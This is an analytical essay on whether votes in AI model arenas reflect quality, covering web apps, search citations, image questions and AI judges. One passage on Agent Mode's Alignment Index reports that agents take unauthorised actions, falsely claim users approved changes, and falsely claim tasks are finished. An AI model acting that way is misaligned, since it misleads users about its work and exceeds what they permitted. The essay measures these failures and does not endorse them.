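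Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much appearance affects votes on web pages built by models. Arena's style-adjusted rankings cover text, vision, search and documents. For its web leaderboard, Arena has mentioned only a possible future breakdown by visual quality and whether the code runs. BigCodeArena let voters rate correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design separately, so one could use its data to check which of these best predicts the overall vote. Its rankings use only the overall vote.

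For web apps, the AI judges saw only a screenshot of the opening screen, and it improved their predictions by just a few points. One might expect a larger gain if first impressions decided most votes, so this suggests that looks matter less to voters than one might fear. The evidence is weak, though, because the judges may have different taste from the voters and a screenshot reveals a crash as well as a colour scheme.

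Arena's category rankings also hint that voters don't reward the same polished look whatever the request. Arena reported that GPT-5.5 was especially strong on simulations and games, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out on marketing sites and consumer apps. But the same pattern would appear if voters judged only by looks and GPT-5.5 made better-looking games while Muse Spark made better-looking marketing sites.

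Zilinskas and colleagues listed a randomised trial of chat formatting as a next step. That kind of trial would be easier with web pages, because their colours, fonts and spacing usually come from styling code that an arena could change without affecting what the buttons do. The arena could also repeat the trial with one function disabled, to measure how many of the votes gained through good design are lost when something breaks.

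## Do votes on software hold up when reviewers and tests check them?

On BigCodeArena, most sessions with a running program lasted half a minute or less. Having someone else examine the same software more carefully can show how much voters miss. Expert reviewers did this for votes from WebDev Arena and picked the same winner as the original voter about three-quarters of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, they agreed with the voter only a little over half the time.

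### Two reviewers recheck 100 votes

For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) filtered 10,501 votes released by WebDev Arena to get a reliable set of web page comparisons for testing AI judges. Removing repeated prompts left 6,730. A language model then rejected prompts that were unsafe, unclear or asked for too little interaction, which left 2,460. Under its instructions, a request for a chess game scores 9 out of 10 for interaction and passes, while a site selling craft chocolate bars scores 5 and fails. Finally, the researchers ran both apps in each pair and kept the 1,713 pairs in which both loaded properly.

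Before relabelling anything, they took 100 pairs and had two reviewers use the running apps and choose a winner or a tie. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, both with a background in software engineering. The results were as follows:

| Who is compared | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Reviewers and original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% |

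Voters and reviewers agreed on 53% of pairs with ties included, and on 77.4% of pairs where both named a winner. Guessing would give about a third and a half, respectively, so the votes clearly carry information. Many of the disagreements were about whether there was a winner. Both sides can have named a winner in at most 0.53/0.774, or about 68%, of the pairs, because otherwise agreement on those pairs alone would exceed 53% of the total. The voter or the reviewer must therefore have called a tie in at least 31 of the 100 pairs.

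One can also estimate how often the voters were right, with a strong assumption. Let e be the chance that a reviewer picks the better app and v the chance that a voter does, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

e² + (1 − e)² = 0.913, which gives e ≈ 0.95.

In the same way, for a reviewer and a voter,

ev + (1 − e)(1 − v) = 0.774, which gives v ≈ 0.80.

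On this estimate, voters who name a winner pick the better app about 80% of the time, close to the 74% for math problems with exactly one correct answer. The sample is too small to tell the two rates apart, since the 77.4% has a margin of error of about ten points.

The assumption probably makes the reviewers look more accurate than they are. Two colleagues with similar training may like the same designs and overlook the same faults, so they would agree even when they were wrong. It is also unclear whether a reviewer should overrule a voter, since the person who asked for a book review page knows what they had in mind and a reviewer has to infer it from a line of text. On the other hand, the filtering removed pairs in which an app didn't load, which are the faults voters notice most easily, so agreement over all of WebDev Arena's votes could well be higher.

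### What a checklist changes

Li and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to personal taste. They also objected to the "both bad" option, because voters may choose it when both apps are flawed but one is plainly better.

Their remedy was a checklist for each request, called a rubric tree, which breaks the request into yes-or-no tests, about 30 on average. Writing one by hand took around 20 minutes, so after a trial with 50 handwritten lists they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rest. With the handwritten lists, two reviewers agreed on 92.0% of pairs, up from 65.0%. Leaving out ties, agreement rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%. The checklist therefore seems to have helped mainly with deciding when two apps were equally good, and less with deciding which was better.

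The reviewers then used generated checklists to label a sample of 700 pairs, of which 654 remained after a last round of exclusions. They chose a winner in 545 of these and a tie in 109. On a subset that both reviewers labelled, they agreed 89.7% of the time. These labels replaced the original votes, but the main results don't include how many votes this changed. The nearest figure is the 47% disagreement in the first recheck, which was done before the checklists and counted a change from a win to a tie as a full disagreement.

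High agreement between people using the same checklist is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they will agree on whether an item is met even if it shouldn't be on the list. Li and colleagues read the generated lists and found some items too specific and others too broad. The lists also cover more than whether the software works. More than half of the 30 items (about 16) concern layout and design, which a reviewer could judge without clicking anything. Another 11 concern interactive behaviour, and 4 concern the core of the request.

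### Corrected votes and automated tests

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, used automated testing instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A tool adds a counter to every statement in the app's JavaScript, which records whether that statement has run.
2. An AI agent explores the app as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps, without seeing the code or the criteria for success. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the untouched code and suggests what to try.
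3. A program merges near-identical snapshots of the pages into a map of the app's states and the actions that connect them.
4. AI judges use this record to score appearance, ease of use, and how many of the request's criteria the app meets. Each score counts for a third of the total.

The agent tests apps much more thoroughly than a typical voter does. In a trial on 360 apps built by Claude Opus 5, it ran 94% of the functions in the median app.

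To compare the scores with human preferences, Liu and colleagues took 200 votes from an internal copy of Code Arena at Tencent, where they work, and kept the 197 in which both apps were valid. Voters preferred the higher-scoring app in 168 of those 197 votes (85.3%).

But the 85.3% measures agreement with corrected votes. To remove careless ones, six annotators had reviewed every vote and corrected those they thought wrong, and two others had then checked a random fifth. Liu and colleagues don't say how many votes the annotators changed, so we can't tell how often the tests agreed with the original votes. If the annotators reversed 20 votes and the tests agreed with 17 of the new labels, about their average rate, the tests would have matched the original votes on 154 pairs, or 78%. The team must have had the number of corrections, which would have been more useful than the 85.3% for judging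 the original votes.

The tests and the corrected votes disagreed mostly when the two apps had similar scores. They agreed on 74% of the 65 closest pairs and on 49 of the 50 pairs with the widest gaps. The one exception was a pair of Sudoku games, where the preferred app looked more polished but crashed once play began, while the plainer one was playable. An annotator had reviewed this vote, like all the others, and the app that crashed was still labelled as the better one. The people judging the apps may not have tried to play the game, or they may have preferred its design despite the crash.

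#### Why a ranking can be better than its votes

A leaderboard could be sound even if many voters judge by looks, partly because models that make attractive apps also tend to make usable ones. Across the 17 models tested in the same benchmark, average scores for appearance and ease of use had a correlation of 0.85, so a ranking based partly on looks will put the models in roughly the right order. The benchmark's order was close to Code Arena's in September 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Across individual apps, the correlation between appearance and ease of use was only 0.36, so looks are a poor guide to which app in a pair is more usable. A developer who trains on individual votes doesn't get the same benefit from averaging over a model's apps.

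The scores also suggest that looks might decide votes because two leading models will often both deliver what the user asked for, and the user can then reasonably choose the better-looking app. The models' apps met between 87% and 98% of the functional criteria on average. Each request had about seven such criteria, so the best models failed roughly one criterion in every four apps.

These scores come from AI judges, which may share faults with the models they assess. Claude Opus 4.8, the main judge, gave its own apps the highest functional score. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it as judge, Opus 4.8 came second in that category, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order in the overall ranking. Tencent also has an interest in the outcome, since its Hy4 preview model came fifth. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the company has not released the dataset or code.

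### Keeping only votes cast after a minute

A cheaper alternative to rechecking votes is to discard those that look careless. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, did this with votes from Code Arena. Several of them work at Arena, so they had access to information that outsiders lack, including how long each user took. They selected 6,858 comparisons from July 2026 and released 6,390 of them, withholding the rest under internal policies. A comparison had to pass every one of these filters:

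| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The user picked a winner | Ties |
| Both apps use the same React template | Pages built with other tools |
| Both apps build successfully | Apps that fail before anyone can use them |
| The code differs by more than 5% of characters | Nearly identical pairs |
| The user voted between 1 and 10 minutes after the models finished | Very quick and very slow votes |
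| The user was in a known country outside most of Europe | Votes from the EU, the UK, four other European countries and unknown locations |

Only the time limit directly addresses how carefully people voted. In the votes that remain, the median user took 188 seconds, which is enough to try several features. But this is the time between the models' last message and the vote, so someone who spent three minutes testing a booking form can't be distinguished from someone who spent them away from the screen.

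The filter could remove good votes. A user who opens two apps, finds that one has a broken start button, and votes after 20 seconds has judged correctly. Slow votes may include many where the apps were hard to tell apart, and those votes are likely to be less consistent. Requiring both apps to build also removes cases where the functional difference was clearest, much as the loading check did in WebDevJudge.

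These filters leave every record with two different, working apps and a winner, but Chi and colleagues report no test of whether any of them made the votes more accurate, so that the better app wins more often. They could have tested the time limit by having reviewers recheck some of the quick votes and some of the slower ones without knowing which were which.

### What helps an AI judge predict the votes

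The same dataset does offer a clue about what voters respond to. Chi and colleagues asked AI judges to predict each vote from different kinds of evidence. With only the code, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of votes correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A screenshot of the opening page raised this to 67.6%. Adding a recording of an AI agent clicking through the app raised it to 69.1%. (GPT-5.6 Luna, another judge, showed no clear gain from either.)

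Adding the recording to the screenshot helped most, on average, for simulations (2.8 points) and games (1.7 points), the apps whose behaviour matters most. The recording should have added nothing if voters went only by the opening screen, so this is reasonable evidence that some voters notice how an app behaves.

In a separate experiment on games, the researchers trained models to predict votes from the recordings without any code. The models predicted 64.4% of votes correctly from the first image alone, 67.8% from the first four images, and 69.3% from the full recording of 26 images. The first image, taken before anything had happened in the game, therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing. But games with a good first image are also more likely to work, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the votes were about looks.

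No judge got much above 70%, and it is tempting to blame the judges. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the votes. Take a judge that picks the better app 85% of the time and voters who do so 80% of the time, as in the estimate from WebDevJudge. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%

of pairs. A fairly good judge would then look mediocre when scored against raw votes. This may be part of the reason why Liu and colleagues reached 85% on corrected votes while Chi and colleagues reached 69% on uncorrected ones, although the two teams also used different judges, apps and voters.

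AI judges have weaknesses too. On the relabelled pairs in WebDevJudge, the best AI judge, GPT-4.1 (a model from early 2025), agreed with 70.3% of the labels, compared with 84.6% for a human. These figures include ties, so they are not comparable with those above. GPT-4.1 relied heavily on the code, and its agreement fell by almost ten points without it but by less than one point without the screenshot.

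Li and colleagues traced some of the errors with 502 small tests of whether a page could perform a particular task. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, recognised 90% of the tasks that worked, but 28% of the tasks it passed didn't work. An AI agent that clicked through the pages passed fewer broken tasks but missed 30% of the working ones, often because it had failed to operate the page. Both were right 75% of the time. Judges could also be too literal. In one case, the checklist called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". The AI judges marked the feature as missing, while a human accepted it.

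### Complaints and outcomes in Agent Mode

Arena has also begun to collect evidence other than votes. In Agent Mode, a user gives one AI agent a job with several steps, such as building a website, and the agent can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena assigns the model at random and doesn't reveal its name, even after the user has given feedback. There is no second answer to compare it with. The ranking combines four measures, which Arena last revised on 18 November 2026:

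- Task completion is how often users explicitly confirm that the job is done.
- Praise versus complaint compares the positive and negative things users write while working on a task.
- Steerability is how often the agent's next response satisfies a user who has just corrected it.
- Bash reliability is how few attempts the agent needs to recover after causing a command to fail. (Bash is a program for running typed commands.)

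Arena estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average model and gives the four measures equal weight. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because no model gets systematically easier jobs or more patient users. The system may switch models mid-session if it predicts that a response will fail, which complicates the comparison slightly.

The new measures depend less on first impressions, since some sessions run to hundreds of turns and a user who keeps working with an app has more chances to find its faults. But three of the four still depend on what the user notices, so they miss hidden security faults, as votes do. The fourth, Bash reliability, doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but it measures how well the agent recovers from its mistakes, not whether the finished product works.

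A complaint does have one clear advantage over a vote, because it identifies the fault. Chi and colleagues used complaints from Agent Mode to build a second dataset, with 222 versions of various games. For example, if a user wrote that the player fell through the platforms, a language model turned this into a requirement that the player be able to stand on them. A human then checked whether the game met the requirement. In total, the games failed 323 requirements and met 89.

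When AI judges were tested again on faults that users had complained about, the stronger judges still missed many. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 63% of the failed requirements from the code alone and 71% when it could also play the game. The dataset can't be used to count the faults that users missed, because it includes only faults that somebody complained about.

### The Alignment Index

Some failures are hard for users to notice because the agent's own account hides them. Arena (2026) introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October with a comparison of 27 models across 90,000 Agent Mode sessions, or about 3,300 per model. It counts three kinds of failure:

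- An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- A false attribution credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts, as when an agent claims that the user approved a change they never mentioned. It has nothing to do with citing the wrong source.
- A deceptive completion is a claim that a task is finished when it isn't.

The last of these, deceptive completion, matters most for judging software. A user who believes the agent's false claim may confirm the task, which gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Arena has records of both confirmations and deceptive completions from the same service, so it could directly measure how often users are fooled by calculating how often they confirm a task in sessions with a deceptive completion.

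Arena's guide to Agent Mode defines the three failures but doesn't explain how Arena detects them or how often the detection is wrong. When a failure is rare, even a good detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a deceptive completion, and a detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions. In 90,000 sessions it would flag 1,710 real cases and 1,764 false ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. The ranking could still be accurate if the false alarms were spread evenly over the models, but it would be misleading if the detector wrongly flagged some agents more often, such as those that describe their work briefly.

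## What do voters in search arenas reward?

The evidence so far suggests that voters in search arenas like links a good deal, but there is little sign that they check them. A model that searches the web usually puts links next to its claims, and a reader can open a page to see whether it supports what the model wrote. This should make a false claim in a search answer easier to catch than an agent's false claim to have finished a job, which the user may have no easy way to check. Votes on search answers could therefore be unusually well informed if voters opened the links.

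### What people asked

Search Arena opened on 18 March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena. Users knew that the two anonymous models could search the web, and the answers came with clickable citations and a list of references. *Search Arena*, a paper by researchers at UC Berkeley, covers 24,069 conversations, 12,652 votes and 13 models from the seven weeks to 8 May. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and 58.3% of the prompts were in English.

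Three of the researchers read 100 of the prompts and defined nine categories of intent, which GPT-4.1 then used to label the whole dataset. Only 19.3% of the prompts were requests for a simple fact, such as who invented lambda calculus. The rest were requests for things like a laptop recommendation, the pros and cons of nuclear energy, or instructions for renewing a passport. A good answer to one of these contains many claims, and usually no single claim determines whether the answer is right.

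The search tab also changed what people asked. In samples of 100 prompts from each arena, 61% of Search Arena prompts requested current facts about real-world entities, events or products, compared with 25% in the general text arena. Programming help was less common in Search Arena (8% compared with 23%), as was creative writing (5% compared with 20%). A separate page attracts different questions, while a filter can only select from those people ask on a general chat page.

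### Length matters less for simple facts

The researchers estimated style effects in the same way as Arena's style control. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 on factual lookups. If a unit is one standard deviation, as in Arena's method, then a one-unit advantage in length between otherwise equal models gives

P = 1/(1+exp(-0.334)) ≈ 0.58 over all prompts, and

P = 1/(1+exp(-0.156)) ≈ 0.54 on factual lookups.

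The overall coefficient includes the factual lookups, so comparing the two somewhat understates the difference between lookups and other prompts. If the overall coefficient is roughly an average over prompts, the coefficient for the other four-fifths must be about 0.38, which corresponds to a 59% chance of winning.

This is direct evidence that how much style influences votes depends on the task, because the interface, the models and the regression were the same in both cases. Only the prompts and, to some extent, the people who wrote them differed.

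A difference in scale probably doesn't explain the gap between the two coefficients. They would be on different scales if the researchers standardised length separately within factual lookups. But even then, doubling an answer's length would be worth the same in both cases only if relative length varied less than half as much on factual lookups as it does overall (0.156/0.334 ≈ 0.47).

Random guessing doesn't explain the gap well either. It would shrink the differences between models as well as the effect of length, but the best and worst search models were 188 points apart on prompts that asked for a fact or a summary of facts, compared with 175 points on the other prompts.

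Still, length could count for less on factual lookups because extra text is less useful there, not because voters judge more carefully. Someone who wants a date has little use for three more paragraphs, which someone who wants an analysis may well need. Answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, against 393 for analysis.

Across Search Arena, response length mattered about as much as in general chat, or more. LMSYS's coefficient for length alone in Chatbot Arena was 0.267. In its first analysis of Search Arena, based on about 7,000 votes from before mid-April, Arena estimated 0.255, and the larger dataset gave 0.334. Moving search questions to their own arena therefore did not visibly weaken the effect of length, except on one kind of question within that arena.

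### A cue that ordinary chat lacks

A separate arena can also introduce new features that sway voters. Arena's style control for chat has no term for citations, which chat answers without web search rarely contain. In Search Arena, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer with a one-unit advantage wins 55% of battles between equal models. Longer answers tend to contain more citations, but length doesn't fully explain the citation effect, because length and citations both stayed statistically significant when Arena put them into one regression.

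The effect of citations also varied by task, but not in the same way as the effect of length. It was largest on requests for analysis, and the researchers found no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. Perhaps citations matter less for guidance because people who follow instructions soon find out whether they work, which they can't do with an analysis. Sources may also be more useful in an analysis.

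#### Do voters notice whether a citation supports the claim?

To test this, the researchers sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of intent, 780 in all, and did the following:

1. They downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents, and used transcripts for videos. They dropped samples whose pages they couldn't obtain.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it.
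3. The same model read the page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the results.
4. The researchers counted each kind of citation in each answer and added these counts to the Bradley–Terry regression.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had 0.273. A one-unit advantage in either corresponds to a win rate of 57%, so these estimates suggest that voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but if they were rare, even a real penalty from voters would be hard to detect.

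The two coefficients are reported to three decimal places, but they are less precise than that. In RSI Arena, the length coefficient had a margin of about ±0.2 with 795 votes, and the margin with 780 conversations can't be much smaller. Voters could therefore favor supporting citations noticeably more than irrelevant ones without the test detecting it. The test gives stronger evidence that irrelevant citations don't reduce an answer's votes.

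Some irrelevant citations are subtle. The researchers saw models invent a connection between a claim and a page, but also cite a loosely related page or infer slightly more than the page stated. A voter has to open the link and read the page to catch any of these. The claim may also be true even though the page doesn't support it, in which case a voter who rewards the answer has misjudged its sourcing but not its content. If the regression contained only the three citation counts, length could also explain part of the 0.273, since answers with many irrelevant citations are probably longer.

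Even with these reservations, the result weakens the case that a specialised arena makes votes more trustworthy. The number of citations would be a fair guide to quality if voters rewarded only those that support the claims they are attached to. When voters reward unsupported links about as much as supported ones, the number of links influences votes much like bold text does. Search Arena voters still favour longer answers, and they also favour answers with more citations, which are easier to add than to back with a page that supports the claim.

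King, Miroyan and Wu interpreted the same findings more favorably in *search arena update*, although King and Miroyan also co-wrote the paper. They wrote that references make answers feel grounded and credible "Even if users don't click the links", and that "Trust is earned through transparency." They gave no figures on how often users click. But a link that nobody opens makes an answer feel credible whether or not it deserves to, so their explanation of the votes fits the concern raised in the paper.

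#### Which sources voters preferred

The kind of source cited made a small difference to votes. The coefficient was 0.073 for technical sites such as Stack Overflow, 0.061 for blogs and forums, 0.057 for social media and −0.071 for Wikipedia. Each of these changes the chance of winning an even battle by less than two percentage points. The researchers looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found reasonable explanations other than poor judgment by voters. Wikipedia articles are often long and broad, and they don't suit questions about recent events. In one battle about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports section, which had more current information.

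Voters respond to more than the number of links. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro-high, which reasons before it answers, cites fewer sources than sonar-pro-high, which uses the same search system. On prompts that asked for facts or summaries of facts, the reasoning model led by 51 points, enough to win 57% of their battles. On all other prompts the two were level. The reasoning model's longer answers are unlikely to explain its lead, because length should have helped it on the other prompts too.

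### One model in two arenas

The researchers also ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in both the text arena and Search Arena. In the text arena, the model with web search faced only itself without search, and the researchers turned off its inline citations so they couldn't affect the votes. In Search Arena, the model without search faced all the search models.

| | Text arena | Search Arena |
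|---|---|---|
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Voters preferred the answer with search | 143 (26%) | 126 (40%) |
| Voters preferred the answer without search | 156 (29%) | 90 (29%) |
| Ties | 245 (45%) | 99 (31%) |
| p-value | 0.244 | 0.009 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if voters had no real preference. Search made no detectable difference to votes in the text arena, but answers with search clearly won in Search Arena. (The published p-values match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double them, to about 0.49 and 0.02, without changing the conclusions.) Someone relying on the text arena's overall result would have had no reason to think web search was worth having. This is good evidence for the modest claim that a narrower ranking is more informative about a particular use.

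The reason the version without search lost is harder to identify. It presumably had no pages to cite, so it may have lost votes for its missing links as well as its missing information. Suppose an invented value of one half for the standard deviation of the relative difference in citations. An answer with no citations is then two standard deviations behind any answer that has some. This lowers its log-odds of winning by 2 × 0.209 = 0.418, which gives it 40% of the votes against an otherwise equally good rival. In the experiment, the version without search won 42% of the battles that had a winner, so missing links could in principle account for the whole loss.

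The results by intent suggest that the information in the answers mattered too. In Search Arena, the gap was clearest on factual lookups (p = 0.00006). If missing links alone explained the gap, it should have been clearest on requests for analysis, where citations have their largest effect. In the text arena, voters preferred the version with search on factual lookups (p = 0.012), even though they saw no citations and had no reason to expect a search. This is probably the paper's best evidence that voters respond to substance, because both answers came from the same underlying model. It isn't conclusive, since the researchers tested several kinds of intent and one could reach p = 0.012 by chance, but one would have predicted a preference for search on factual lookups.

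On text-processing tasks such as summarising and translating, voters in the text arena leaned towards the version without search (p = 0.077). That version used lists and headings somewhat more often, so its layout may have helped.

The researchers also noted that ties were less common in Search Arena, and took this as a sign that answers differ more there. This is hard to judge because the text arena only paired versions of the same model, which often give similar answers.

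### Do the votes go to better answers?

To check that users weren't voting at random, the researchers had three expert annotators judge 100 samples. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error is at least nine points because the sample is so small. Reviewers and voters agreed more often on web pages, at 77.4%, but the two samples are too small to establish a difference.

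The researchers don't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct. They argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it, so they expect some disagreement. This is reasonable for many search questions. For example, an outsider can't tell whether someone who asks for "the best laptop" wants the fastest one or one that fits in a small bag.

The argument works less well for the one-fifth of prompts that ask for a fact, such as who invented lambda calculus, because the correct answer is the same for every user. Measuring agreement on factual lookups alone would have been a useful test. Knowing how often the experts agreed with each other would also help. If they disagreed a third of the time, taste probably explains the 68%, but if they nearly always agreed, as the two WebDevJudge reviewers did when both named a winner, the users were probably missing something.

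A comparison with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions written by experts, offers another view of what the votes measure. The researchers gave the search models 500 of its questions, and every model got between 89% and 93% right. Their win rates in Search Arena were much further apart:

| Model, with search | SimpleQA accuracy | Win rate, all prompts | Win rate, facts and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
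| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| sonar-pro-high | 93.2% | 63.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4o mini matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA but won its battles less than half as often, even on prompts about facts. Arena had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were nearly twice as long as those of most OpenAI and Perplexity models, and that OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, about two per answer. Voters may have been rewarding longer answers and more citations. Or Gemini may have been better at handling real questions, which are messier than SimpleQA's. Every model scores about 90% on SimpleQA, so its scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

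### Correlation, and one small experiment

The researchers describe their analysis of votes as purely correlational and leave controlled tests to future work. The votes are hard to interpret mainly because a model that finds more useful pages will tend to write a longer answer with more citations, and users may be voting for the information it found. Perplexity's sonar-pro, for example, won 63.9% of its battles with a setting that retrieves more web content, against 57.6% with the standard setting. The extra retrieval brought more citations, longer answers and more information, and the votes don't show which of these raised the win rate. The same change made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

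Arena did randomise one feature, the format of the citations. Each provider has its own format, which could reveal a model's identity, so the site showed some answers in the provider's format and others in a standard one. In Arena's first analysis, the standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, equivalent to a win rate of about 51%. The later paper found no significant effect. Citation format therefore matters very little, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence on the number of citations because Arena randomised the format.

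An arena could test the effect of citation count in much the same way. It could hide a random half of the links in some answers, leave the text unchanged, and measure how many votes those answers lose. Hiding only the links whose pages don't support the claims would show whether those links really win votes.

### What Arena has done since

Arena launched a search leaderboard on its new site on 6 August 2025. Less than three weeks later, it announced that style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the matter. Arena has since published the search ranking both with and without style control. Its changelog through late October 2026 mentions no control for citations, and there seem to be no published citation coefficients from the later votes.

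By 25 February 2026 the *Search Arena* leaderboard had 247,944 votes on 22 models, about 20 times as many votes as the paper analysed. In October 2026 Arena added eight more models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The estimates of citation effects all come from spring 2025 models and may not hold for models that search and cite differently.

Controlling for citations would not be straightforward. When the researchers adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source together, the models' scores moved closer together, especially those of Perplexity's top three. Some of the difference that disappeared may have reflected quality, since the researchers acknowledge that accuracy and coverage could correlate with citations. Adjusting for the total number of citations would also discount both supporting and irrelevant ones.

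A fairer adjustment would count only the citations that don't support their claims, but that requires fetching and reading the cited pages. At the paper's rate of about 26 pages per conversation, checking all 247,944 votes would require reading over 6 million pages. A random sample of 10,000 battles would require about 260,000 pages and should reduce the margin on each coefficient to roughly ±0.06. Arena has already done checks on a larger scale than that for its factuality leaderboard, but it checked whether the claims were true, not whether the cited pages supported them.

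## What do voters reward when the question is about an image?

Votes about images are a good test of whether people choose the more accurate answer when checking is easy. The voter already has the image on the screen, whereas a search voter has to open another page to check a citation. Length still affects image votes about as much as votes in text chat, and it seems to matter most for captions, even though the voter can see everything the model is describing.

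### An image on the ordinary chat page

Arena's vision arena began on the same page as its text chat. If a user attached an image to the first message, the site picked two models that could read images; otherwise, it picked two text models. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) explain in *VisionArena* that they wanted people who came to chat in text to try images too. The vision arena was therefore partway between a filter and a fully separate arena, because it had different models and questions but the same page and probably many of the same voters.

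In an early look at the data, LMSYS (2024) noticed people asking for captions, solutions to math problems, explanations of memes, stories, and help with documents. Chou and colleagues later released 200,000 conversations with 45 models and a separate set of 30,000 battles between 17 models, all from February to September 2024. The site offered a random picture to users who didn't have one, but the researchers left those pictures out of the battle set, which avoids the problem WebDev Arena had with its sample prompts.

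People still brought less serious work to battles than to direct chats. Homework made up 31% of the chats but 18% of the battles, while humour made up 6% of the chats and 12% of the battles, and captioning 11% and 17%. Chou and colleagues suspect that people with a job to do went straight to a commercial model they could use for free. If so, the votes underrepresent the users with the most reason to care whether an answer is right.

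### Length by task

Chou and colleagues ran Arena's style regression on each category of battle. They added the number of named entities in an answer (names of people, places and so on) as a rough measure of how specific it was. The results for length were as follows:

| Task | Share of battles | Length coefficient | "Both bad" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 17% | 0.46 | 11% |
| Creative writing | 7% | 0.36 | 14% |
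| Humour | 12% | 0.30 | 18% |
| Reading text | 61% | 0.25 | 21% |
| Coding | 10% | 0.20 | 29% |
| Diagrams | 24% | 0.20 | 26% |
| Homework | 18% | 0.19 | 31% |
| Identifying people, places or objects | 6% | 0.17 | 22% |
| All battles | 100% | 0.27 | 19% |

Between equal models, a response with a one-unit advantage in length wins 61% of caption battles and 55% of homework battles. The overall length coefficient of 0.27 is close to LMSYS's 0.249 for text chat, so adding an image did not visibly weaken the effect of length. The coefficients for headers, lists and bold text were mostly close to zero.

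#### Is the contrast statistically secure?

Chou and colleagues conclude that captioning and humour depend heavily on style, but they give no margins of error for these coefficients. Captioning and homework each have 5,000 or more battles. Going by the margins in RSI Arena, that should give a margin of about ±0.07 for each coefficient and ±0.10 for the difference between them. The actual difference is 0.27, which would exceed the margin even if half the votes were ties that contributed nothing, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

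The case for humour is much weaker. The humour coefficient is only 0.03 above the overall figure and 0.05 above the one for reading text, and both differences are well within the margin. Even its lead of 0.11 over homework is about the size of the margin.

The categories also overlap. According to the supplement to *VisionArena*, the labeller, Gemini 1.5 Flash, counted a question as reading text if it required reading "in any capacity", so that category also includes 86% of homework battles, 66% of humour battles and 46% of captioning battles. Its coefficient of 0.25 therefore reflects a mixture of tasks, and is weak evidence of what people reward when they just want a receipt typed out. Homework is the better example of a task with a definite answer, partly because it rarely overlaps with captioning (3%). The labeller also agreed closely with stronger models on homework and captioning, but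 it missed over a third of the humour prompts.

As with factual lookups in Search Arena, a difference in scale could explain part of the gap between captioning and homework. To explain all of it, relative length would have to vary 2.4 times as much among captions as among homework answers. That is a lot, even though "Describe this picture" can get one line or a whole page. Voters guessing on difficult homework could also have lowered the homework coefficient.

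#### Description and recognition in WildVision

Data from an independent arena offer some support for the contrast. In *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 8,076 votes in 102 days on a site for questions about images. They published separate scores for descriptive and recognition questions, along with the average length of each model's answers to a set of 500 prompts.

Across the 21 models with a published answer length, the correlation between length and a model's advantage on description over recognition works out to about 0.58. For example, Google's Gemini Pro Vision averaged 66 tokens per answer, and the open model LLaVA-NEXT-34B averaged 165. Gemini led by 69 points on recognition, enough to win 60% of their battles, but LLaVA led by 63 points on description, enough to win 59%. Wordy models may be better at describing things, but the same pattern would also appear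 if voters rewarded length more in descriptions.

### Rankings by category

In the 2024 data, the order of the leading models varied very little between categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro (an experimental version), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the top three places in six of the eight task categories. Gemini was first on captions, humour and homework, and GPT-4o was first on reading text and diagrams.

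Lower down the ranking, some models placed quite differently by task, partly because of style. InternVL2, an open model that wrote unusually long answers for its class, ranked 9th overall, 11th on homework and 7th on captions. With style control, it fell to 10th on captions. LLaVA 1.6 ranked 14th overall and 9th on humour, but fell to 12th on humour with style control. Style control moved the 17 models by an average of 1.5 places on captions, 1.2 on humour, 0.7 on homework and 0.4 on reading text. That fits the coefficients, although scores may also be closer together on captions, which would make ranks there easier to change.

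In 2025 LMArena relaunched the vision categories with new definitions:

- Captioning covers requests for a general description of an image.
- Creative writing covers stories and other imaginative work.
- Diagrams covers questions that require understanding a graph, chart or figure.
- Entity recognition covers identifying and explaining specific objects or people.
- Homework covers solving problems from pictures of assignments.
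- Humour covers finding what is funny in an image or explaining the joke.
- OCR (optical character recognition) covers questions about the text in an image.

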